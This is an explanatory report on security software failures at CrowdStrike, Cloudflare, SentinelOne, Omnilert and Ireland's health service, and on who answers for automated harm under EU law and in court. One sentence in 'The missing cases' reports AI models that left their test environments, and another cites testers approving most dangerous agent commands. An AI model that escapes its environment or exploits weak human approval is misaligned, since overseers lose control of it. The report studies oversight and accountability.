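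CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in the number of inputs. The definition for this type of file listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. Four earlier releases caused no harm because they accepted any value for the 21st input, so the sensor never tried to read it. The new file required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read the missing input, read past the end of its list, and crashed Windows.

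An automatic validator, which was an ordinary program and not an AI model, had passed the file because the validator also assumed 21 inputs. Two AI models that share a blind spot can fail in the same way. CrowdStrike had also been reassured by the four earlier releases, although none of them had tested the faulty part. Morley's earned autonomy carries the same risk, because a system's past successes may not have tested the part that later fails.

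CrowdStrike would very probably have caught the fault with a staged release. Its file could crash any Windows machine with a recent sensor, so even a first group of 30 machines would have been more than enough to reveal the problem.

Withdrawing the file protected only the computers that hadn't yet received it. TechRadar notes that staff had to repair the others by hand unless they could automate the work. CrowdStrike stopped the damage in 78 minutes, but its customers took more than ten days to repair most of it, with about 99% of sensors back online by the evening of 29 July. Anyone deciding whether to rate an action as "reversible" should judge by how long the affected machines would take to repair.

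CrowdStrike has since added the missing check on the number of inputs, widened its tests, and hired two outside firms to review the code. It now releases new files to successively larger groups, pausing after each to check for crashes or a jump in false positives, and customers can choose when and where to accept them. A customer who waits a day also gets new detections a day late, but a delay of an hour or two seems minor compared with ten days of repairs.

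A file containing hand-written patterns caused the crash, and CrowdStrike had treated that file as mere configuration data. The learned models in CrowdStrike's product had no part in the crash. They come with new versions of the sensor, which the company was already releasing in stages.

### Cloudflare's self-updating file

Cloudflare sits between websites and their visitors, speeding up traffic and filtering out attacks. One of its filters uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model depends on a file that lists the features (traits of a request) it uses. Software rebuilds this file every five minutes and sends it to Cloudflare's whole network so the model can keep up with new kinds of bots.

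On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions made the software list many features twice. The file normally held about 60 features, but the duplicates pushed it past a limit of 200, and the program that routes traffic crashed when it tried to load the file. Visitors to X, OpenAI, Anthropic and many other services had problems, according to ThousandEyes, Cisco's network-monitoring business. The times below come from Cloudflare (2025).

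| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | Customers' visitors see the first errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem; people start investigating a minute later |
| 13:05 | Engineers route two services around the failing program, which reduces the harm |
| 13:37 | The team is confident that the bot file is the trigger and works on restoring an old version |
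| 14:24 | Engineers stop the software from producing and sending new files |
| 14:30 | A good file is in place and most traffic flows again |
| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare noticed the problem within three minutes but needed about two hours to find the cause. Engineers were introducing the permission change gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network kept recovering and failing again, which looked more like an attack than a bug. By coincidence, Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's servers, went down at the same time, and some of the team suspected an attacker was targeting both.

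Cloudflare rolled out the database change in stages, which made the fault harder to recognise, but released the file without staging it, so the fault reached every machine.

The limit of 200 features acted as a guardrail by stopping the model from using too much memory. The limit worked, but nobody had planned properly for what the program should do on reaching it. Continuing to use the previous file would have avoided the outage. Cloudflare said it would check its own configuration files as strictly as customers' input, add more switches that turn a feature off everywhere at once, and review how each part of the program handles errors. The list of fixes it published that day doesn't include sending the file to a few machines first, perhaps because Cloudflare considers it critical to distribute the file quickly.

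### Visitors who looked like bots

Some of Cloudflare's customers were still on an older version of the routing program, which didn't crash but failed to calculate bot scores. It gave every request a zero, the score for an obvious bot. Websites that had told Cloudflare to block bots would have turned away large numbers of real people. Cloudflare acknowledges this but doesn't give a count.

A crash produces an error page that everyone recognises as an outage, but a site owner on the old version who checked the figures would probably have seen what looked like a filter stopping a flood of bots. Turning off the blocking rule was also awkward, because an owner had to sign in to Cloudflare's dashboard, and the sign-in page depended on Turnstile, another Cloudflare test for telling people from bots, which had failed too. Customers who weren't already signed in had trouble getting in from 11:30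 to 13:10, and again from 14:40 to 15:30. Visitors had even less recourse, because they had no account with Cloudflare and no way to show that they were human.

Cloudflare Access, which checks employees' identity before letting them into their company's internal applications, also refused most new logins until 13:05. Employees who were already logged in could keep working.

The learned model never scored these visitors, and the error was to treat a missing score as a bad one. The program could have let everyone through instead, which would have left the sites open to bots for three hours. A bookshop would probably prefer that, but a site selling concert tickets might not, so it would make sense for Cloudflare to let each customer choose beforehand.

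### A security team without a console

SentinelOne sells EDR software that its customers manage through an online console. On 29 May 2025, the creation of a new account triggered a control system that the company was about to retire. The system compared SentinelOne's network settings with its own outdated copy, treated the differences as errors, and "restored" an empty list of network routes, which deleted the existing ones. SentinelOne (2025) attributes the deletion to an ordinary software flaw, and no learned model was involved.

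The routes disappeared at 13:37 UTC, and monitoring alerted the engineers at 13:50. At 14:27 they found that the routes were missing, but they had to restore some manually, which took until 20:05. Customers couldn't sign in for about six and a half hours. Customers' scripts couldn't reach the service either, and SentinelOne's managed response teams, whom some customers pay to watch their networks, lost visibility as well. Clearing the backlog of data took until 10:00 the next morning.

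The sensors on customers' computers kept working throughout. SentinelOne designs them to detect and respond to threats without a cloud connection or human help, and that day the design protected its customers. It also meant that the software could act while customers could neither see what it did nor correct it. If it had isolated a payment server at two in the afternoon, nobody could have used the console to release it until the evening. SentinelOne doesn't report any such case.

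People who were on the loop at 13:36 were out of the loop a minute later, without having chosen to be. An expiry timer that runs on the isolated machine and doesn't wait for a message from the vendor would help, as would a tested way to release a machine by hand.

SentinelOne was also slow to tell its customers. It put a notice on its support portal at 14:50 but didn't email everyone until 18:27, nearly five hours after the routes had gone. A SOC that loses its console has to work out whether the vendor or an intruder is responsible, and the right response differs in each case. SentinelOne had no well-known status page outside its production systems. It has promised one, along with backups of the routes, tested recovery tools, and an audit to check that nothing else can trigger the old control system. Its US government customers, who use a separate environment, were not affected.

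### An alert that reviewers had cancelled

Baltimore County's public schools use Omnilert, which searches the images from thousands of cameras for guns. Trained safety staff look at each alert and either confirm it, in which case they call the police, or cancel it. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student at Kenwood High School who had been holding a bag of chips. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

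- At 7:04 p.m. Omnilert sent the alert.
- By 7:06 three reviewers, one of them from the county police, had looked at it and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the school's principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after hours.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, looking for a suspicious person with a weapon.

WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* quotes Allen as saying, "Police showed up, like eight cop cars." The officers drew their guns and, according to press reports collected by the AI Incident Database, handcuffed him.

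The model was wrong, but the reviewers caught the mistake within two minutes. They did far better than most of the approvers in the experiments on automation bias. But Omnilert had sent the same alert to 15 people, five from the school system and ten from the police, and most of them had no part in the decision and were only being kept informed. According to the Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that the principal opened the link in the text message and enlarged the picture, which made it easy to miss the later text cancelling the alert. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff. By the time the principal noticed the cancellation, the police had already cleared the school grounds.

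Fewer than 1% of Omnilert's thousands of alerts in the county had required a call to the police. A principal who knew that and hadn't heard from the reviewers would have had good reason to wait. However, the inspector general couldn't confirm that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance records.

The district retrained its administrators and the police in November and said it would adopt the inspector general's recommendations to review how many people receive alerts, have staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. Changing who receives alerts seems likely to help more than training. If everyone except the reviewers had received only confirmed alerts, this alert would never have reached the principal. But waiting for confirmation would delay the response by up to two minutes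 when the gun is real, which a principal with students in the building may refuse to accept. The police could instead call the reviewers while officers are on their way, which would cause less delay.

People also disagree about why the model failed. The inspector general blamed the position and angle of the student's hand, while a company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects, not race. Allen's family, who are Black, don't accept this. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't show that errors affect all students equally. Showing that would require comparing false alarms between groups.

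A SOC can easily make the same mistake. An analyst closes a false alarm about the payment server in two minutes, but the original alert also went to an IT manager's phone. Ten minutes later the manager, trying to help, disconnects the server from the network.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Ireland's Health Service Executive (HSE) runs the country's public hospitals. According to a newspaper story reposted by BreachExchange (2021), someone there opened a malicious file in a phishing email on 18 March 2021, and criminals spent the next eight weeks in the HSE's network. They launched the Conti ransomware on 14 May. The attack led to a shutdown of all the HSE's IT systems nationwide, according to a briefing by HHS, the US health department.

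The HSE published an independent review by the consultancy PwC that December. MITRE (2021) summarises the finding as a failure to respond to several alerts in the weeks before the attack. PwC wrote that the detections "did not result in a cybersecurity incident and investigation initiated by the HSE" (quoted in Vumetric's *Irish Health Service ransomware attack happened after one staffer opened malware-ridden email*, 2021).

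The attack hit more than 80% of the IT at Ireland's Health Service Executive, and 31 of its 54 acute hospitals cancelled services ranging from surgery to radiotherapy, according to The Stack. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Report on the Accounts of the Public Services 2021* (2022) describes how, even with the decryption key, staff had to load software onto each device before anybody could use it again. With more than 70,000 devices, full recovery took four months.

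Eight weeks is far longer than a typical breakout time. Even a day-long approval step would have made no difference, because the HSE never had an action to approve. PwC found that the HSE had no single person responsible for cybersecurity at senior level and no written procedure for responding to an attack. Staff who saw a warning therefore had no obvious person to call.

PwC knew which alerts had mattered, so they look clearer in hindsight than they did to staff at the time. If the HSE's alerts were anything like those in the large SOC where one in 10,000 was real, staff would usually have been right to ignore any particular one. But this is a better excuse for missing one alert than for missing several from the same intrusion over a period of weeks.

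This is the strongest case here for letting software act. A rule that isolated any computer showing signs of a known attack tool might have interrupted only one employee's work for an afternoon in March. An accountable owner would still have had to authorise the rule, decide what it could do to a machine that controls radiotherapy, and answer for any mistakes, and the HSE had nobody in that role. An organisation that can't decide who should respond to an alert will probably also struggle to set limits on its software.

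### Patches in a hurry

In the week beginning 12 November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed, the US aviation regulator halted flights nationwide, customers of large banks couldn't access their money, and the NSA's classified network went down. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a *Washington Sun* report that bank executives and the NSA had blamed outages on hurried patches for flaws that AI had found. That report relied on three unnamed people familiar with private talks. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner also linked the bank and NSA outages to botched patches.

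The evidence is stronger for some outages than for others, and for the NSA's it is fairly good. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence tied the failure to patching of PHP, software that runs many websites. The NSA described a temporary degradation during routine maintenance, which could be the same thing. Microsoft's outage doesn't seem to fit this pattern. Its *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden Windows defect that surfaced when planned maintenance, redirected traffic and the North American peak coincided. Microsoft lists its Defender security products among the affected services, so some SOCs may have had the same trouble as SentinelOne's customers.

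If the patch explanation is right, AI found the flaws and people broke the systems while repairing them. It isn't clear who approved which patch, or what they knew. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the approver "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". His claim is plausible, but he wasn't describing a particular bank.

The number of patches alone may explain the outages, even if organisations were as careful as before. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier. If each fix has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking something important, the chance that at least one does is about 16% with 170 fixes and 75% with 1,400. To get back to 16%, an organisation would have to make each fix about eight times safer, with less time for testing. Bank of America had 3,000 employees and 1,000 contractors working on flaws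 that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed, and it still had an outage that week.

Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance accepts such disruption as necessary for repair, and compares it to closing a cracked bridge. Steinhauer expects the flood of patches to peak and then subside as the underlying flaws disappear. In *'What the hell is going on?'*, Geller (2026) is less optimistic about organisations with ageing systems, and expects them to struggle to upgrade while AI keeps finding serious flaws in those systems.

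### The missing cases

None of these failures involved an AI agent responding wrongly to an attack. Public examples from 2026 are very hard to find. The exceptions are the models that left their test environments, but these were ordered to attack rather than defend. One innocent explanation is that few companies have given such agents the power to act.

But most of these mistakes would not appear in the public record. Even at Microsoft's stated precision, 100,000 automatic containments a year could include 1,000 mistakes. A wrongful isolation usually affects one customer, who undoes it. The customer has little reason to publicize the outage, and the vendor has even less. Publishing the details might also show an attacker how to trigger another.

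The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that response agents are safe. Sometimes nobody will know that an agent was at fault, because a server that drops off the network looks much the same whether the cause is an agent, a faulty cable or an intruder. Cloudflare's engineers at first mistook the effects of a bad file for an attack. The AI Incident Database also relies heavily on press coverage, so it has an entry for Kenwood, where police pointed guns at a teenager, but is unlikely to record an agent locking out an accounts clerk.

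### What spread the harm and what limited it

| Case | Noticed after | Recovered after | What spread the harm | What limited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Not published | More than 10 days for 99% of sensors | A file sent without staging | Withdrawal after 78 minutes |
| Cloudflare | 3 minutes | 3 hours for most traffic | A file sent to every machine | A route around the failing program; an older file |
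| SentinelOne | 13 minutes | 6.5 hours for the console | One control system for all regions | Sensors that didn't need the console; a separate government system |
| Kenwood | 2 minutes | Allen was still in therapy weeks later | An alert copied to 15 people | Nothing until police had arrived |
| HSE | Some time in the eight weeks | 4 months | Warnings that belonged to nobody | The decryption key |

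People usually noticed the problem quickly. SentinelOne's engineers had an alert within 13 minutes, Cloudflare's had one within three, and the Kenwood reviewers needed two. Most of the delay came from finding the cause, repairing machines one by one, or getting a decision to the person about to act on the old information. A company that wants shorter outages may therefore gain more from rehearsing repairs than from buying another monitoring tool.

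The harm was smaller where parts of the system were separate from each other. SentinelOne's government customers had their own environment. Macs didn't load CrowdStrike's file, and neither did Windows machines that were switched off for those 78 minutes. Separation is expensive and makes normal operation less convenient, which is probably why vendors prefer one channel that reaches everybody.

Requiring a person to approve each action would have prevented perhaps one of these failures, the one at SentinelOne, where an engineer might well have refused to replace every route with an empty list. An approver at CrowdStrike would have seen a file that had passed its checks and was of a type that had worked four times before. Cloudflare's software produced 288 bot files a day, too many for anyone to read. At Kenwood, people did review the alert correctly. At the HSE, nobody had the job of deciding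 anything, so an approval request could have been overlooked like the other messages.

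## Who answers for the harm

Suppose security software wrongly takes a payment server offline, and a shop loses a night's sales. The vendor can say that it promised 99% precision and that the customer chose the setting that allows automatic isolation. The manager who chose that setting relied on the vendor's figures. The analyst on duty found out only after the server went offline. The model made the decision, but it can't be sued. All of these excuses may be true, and if everyone accepts them, nobody answers for the lost sales.

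### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in a 2004 paper, "The responsibility gap". People usually hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because one of them could predict and control what it did. Both lose some of that control when a machine keeps learning. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Ghanem sees the extreme case in software that AI writes, reviews and tests, since no person answers for any of the three steps.

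The gap is probably narrower for security software than this suggests. A vendor can predict that its detector will misjudge some servers, even if it can't predict which ones. People also decided whether to exempt the payment server, how many machines the software could isolate at once, and whether to test the restoration. They can answer for those choices without having foreseen the particular mistake. Matthias's argument is stronger when an agent takes a step nobody thought to forbid. Even then, someone may be responsible for a missing limit, as with the test networks that shouldn't have been connected to the internet.

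People can also blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its maker. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the operators took much of the blame even though a light on their panel showed only that a valve had received the command to close, not whether it had closed.

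In a security operations centre, the analyst who approved the 190th request of the day would be the crumple zone, the person blamed for a failure they had little control over. The principal at Kenwood High School was in a similar position. The principal made a mistake, but the district had chosen to send unconfirmed gun alerts to 15 people.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The main oversight duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, stay aware of automation bias, override or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each action. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd,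 where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An action envelope with good monitoring could therefore satisfy the Act.

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their life. Under Article 26, the deployer (the organisation using the system) must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Six months of logs would cover the eight weeks that intruders spent in the Irish health service's network, but not the whole of the time that a backdoor stays in place if it lasts nearly 400 days. The deployer must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

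None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

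High-risk systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Providers can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption is hard to apply to security software because it changes all the time. Depending on whether retraining a detector counts as a significant change, an old product could lose its exemption within weeks or keep it for years.

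### Why most security software falls outside

Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. But recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, says that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*).

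The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of draft examples, shows which AI systems count as high-risk. AI that monitors an electricity grid's computer network for intruders does not, but AI-driven cameras and radar that guard the grid's physical perimeter do. AI that looks for anomalies in the grid's operating data is high-risk in one example, where it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdowns, but not in another, where a human operator checks the results. Many real systems would fit both descriptions.

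Even a true safety component can fall outside the high-risk category. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the operator must also have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU law. The same product could therefore be high-risk at one water company and not at another.

This leaves most of the software in a SOC outside the high-risk rules, including tools that sort alerts, isolate laptops and lock accounts. Agents that write patches or test networks will usually be outside too. A bank or shop can use any of these without the logging and oversight that Articles 12 and 14 require.

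Some cybersecurity components can still be classified as high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) note that recital 55 concerns only critical infrastructure. In a regulated product, a cybersecurity component can count as a safety component if its failure could endanger people or property. A security function that wrongly shuts down a radiotherapy machine during treatment might qualify, if the machine needs an outside safety assessment. The payment server case wouldn't qualify, because the draft excludes purely financial loss.

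A harder case is software that can cut off a water company's control network. The Commission's grid example describes a tool that only alerts staff and runs separately from the systems that control the grid. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's summary, notes that the July amendment also added a paragraph to Article 6 under which AI systems count as safety components if their failure would endanger health and safety. Since a recital can't override an article, a regulator could argue that such software is high-risk despite recital 55. The guidelines won't settle this. They aren't binding, as the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) acknowledge, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading.

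Article 4 does impose one modest duty on every SOC in the EU that uses AI, because it covers all AI systems, whatever their risk. Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI. Until July they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding, but now they don't have to guarantee any particular level.

### Other laws that reach these tools

Several EU laws apply to security software whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk. NIS2 covers network security in important sectors, and DORA covers the resilience of financial firms' IT. The GDPR protects personal data. The Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products, and the new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product.

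| Law | Who has duties | What it adds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Mostly medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, health and transport | Senior management must approve and oversee security measures, and can be liable; first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours | Since October 2024, through national laws, many of them late |
| DORA | Banks, insurers and other financial firms | The board keeps responsibility for IT risk; contracts for critical functions must include audit rights | Since January 2025 |
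| GDPR, Article 22 | Organisations that make significant decisions about people by automated means alone | Limits on such decisions; often a right to human review | Since May 2018 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of digital products, including antivirus, SIEM and intrusion-detection software | Secure design and repair of flaws | Mostly from December 2027 |
| Product Liability Directive | Makers of products, including software | Compensation for individuals without proof of negligence | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |

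NIS2 addresses what went wrong in Ireland more directly than the AI Act does. Ireland's health service had no senior person responsible for cybersecurity, and NIS2 makes management legally responsible for it. NIS2 also counts a serious loss of service as an incident even if no attacker caused it, so an organisation may have to report an outage caused by its own defences. The draft *Implementing Guidance* (2024) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, covers asset inventories and classification. Without both, an action envelope can't distinguish an ordinary server from the one running payroll.

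DORA helps financial firms get some of the evidence that a small customer has little power to demand. A bank that relies on outside security software for a critical function must have a contractual right to inspect and audit the vendor. The bank also remains fully responsible to its regulator and can't pass that responsibility to the vendor by contract.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. It might cover a customer whose bank shut their account because software suspected fraud, but probably not the accounts clerk who lost 48 minutes. An organisation can't escape the article by adding a person who approves everything. EU data-protection regulators' guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and rules out a "token gesture".

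In 2023, the Court of Justice held that a company producing a credit score can itself be making the automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. The ruling didn't concern security software, but by analogy, a security vendor might be making the decision when its customers' analysts nearly always accept its verdicts.

The Product Liability Directive covers injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but a business can't use it to recover lost sales. The Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, so most disputes between a vendor and its customer will still depend on national law and the contract.

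Britain is also revising its rules. Its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was still before Parliament in May, according to Osborne Clarke's *Cyber security* (2026). The firm also repeats the Five Eyes agencies' reminder that a human remains accountable for what an AI agent does. The agencies' guidance isn't law, and it leaves each organisation to work out who that person is.

### Delta and CrowdStrike

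The CrowdStrike outage shows how hard it can be to recover losses even when the cause is clear. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and says it lost $550 million, though it saved $50 million on fuel, according to Gizmodo. It sued CrowdStrike in October 2024. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* explains that Delta accuses the company of gross negligence, which means carelessness well beyond an ordinary mistake, for distributing the file without proper testing or a staged release.

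Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that a judge in Georgia let much of Delta's lawsuit against CrowdStrike continue in May 2025. The judge noted Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it "had tested the July update on one computer before its deployment". Delta can also pursue a claim of computer trespass. CrowdStrike replies that its subscription agreement authorised it to update Delta's machines.

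Reports disagree about how much of the suit survived. ch-aviation mentions only two dropped claims, both of which Delta had withdrawn. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* says the judge threw out the most serious allegations, including fraud and product liability. It adds that Georgia courts dismiss a case at this stage only if they are certain no claim could succeed. The ruling sent the case towards discovery and trial without deciding whether CrowdStrike had been grossly negligent.

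The contract may matter more than who was at fault. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told Security Management that most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap such damages, which could leave Delta with only a "nominal victory". CrowdStrike's lawyers have put its maximum liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. Even $9 million would be less than 2% of Delta's net loss of $500 million. Georgia courts generally don't let a contract limit liability for gross negligence, so Delta needs to prove more than an ordinary mistake to get past the limit.

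CrowdStrike and Microsoft say Delta recovered slowly because its IT was outdated and it refused their help. If a court agrees, Delta may have to bear more of the loss itself. The US government also investigated Delta over the disruption and has since ended its inquiry, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*. Insurance may not cover an airline's losses. Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says* reports that United Airlines' insurer is refusing to pay for the same outage, arguing that third parties have already compensated the airline.

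A customer would find it harder to sue over an AI agent's mistake than over CrowdStrike's faulty file. One test would have revealed the fault in that file, but an agent that mistakes one company's diagnostic tool for an attack could pass the same test on thousands of computers elsewhere. The customer would need to show that the vendor had tested too little in general or had ignored a known pattern of errors, and the vendor holds most of that evidence.

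### Rite Aid

People wrongly flagged by security software usually have no contract with anyone involved. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acted for such people in December 2023, in a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting or other misconduct. The software sent alerts to the phones of employees, who followed customers, told them to leave or called the police. According to the FTC's complaint, staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

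Employees were in the loop throughout, since the software couldn't remove anybody from a shop. But the FTC alleged that Rite Aid hadn't tested the system's accuracy, had used poor-quality pictures, had barely trained employees to expect false matches, and hadn't tracked how often they occurred. Over five days, the system sent more than 900 alerts about a single person from more than 130 shops across the country. Anyone who saw all the alerts together would have known that most were wrong, but an employee in one shop saw only a phone alert that a suspect had walked in.

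The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and ordered it to delete the images and anything it had built from them. It imposed no fine. Rite Aid disputed the allegations and said it had tested the technology in a limited number of shops.

The FTC held Rite Aid responsible, not its employees or the software's suppliers. That avoids what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where blame for a system's failure falls on a person who had little control over it. It also means a buyer can't rely on a supplier's product without checking it. However, the case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations. The settlement also came more than three years after Rite Aid had stopped using the system.

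### Whether naming a person helps

Chismon and Ghanem both want a person to answer for what the software does, but only Chismon wants that person to consider every action. Ghanem's main reason is that current rules don't allow anyone to delegate accountability to a machine. Ghanem adds that people take more care over decisions they expect to have to justify.

An experiment by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, published in 2000, supports the point about care. Students did a simulated flight task with an automated aid that was sometimes wrong. Those who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation-bias errors. But their task was short, and they could check the aid against other instruments. An analyst with 200 approvals a day may have neither the time nor the information to check. A SOC may also miss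 the benefit if it judges its analysts mainly on how fast they clear the queue.

Critics argue that a named overseer can make an unsafe system look acceptable. The legal scholar Ben Green made this case in a 2022 review of 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect, and that the policies then give official approval to flawed tools. He argues that an agency should have to show that its oversight works before it uses a tool. The review didn't cover security software, but its conclusion fits Anthropic's result, in which paid testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Putting a tester's name on each approval would have shown whom to blame, but it might not have stopped many more commands.

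The two sides disagree less if the named person is the one who could have changed the outcome. If a manager gives one reviewer far more actions than anyone could check properly, and a mistake gets through, the manager should answer for it. Article 26 of the AI Act comes close to this principle by requiring that human overseers have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't mention time.

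The accountable owner can also be blamed for failures outside their control. In a small firm, the owner may be a director who can't inspect the vendor's model, negotiate the contract or judge the test results. It would be unfair to blame that director for a flaw in the detector. But the director can still decide whether the software may isolate the payment server without human approval, and can fairly be held responsible for that decision.
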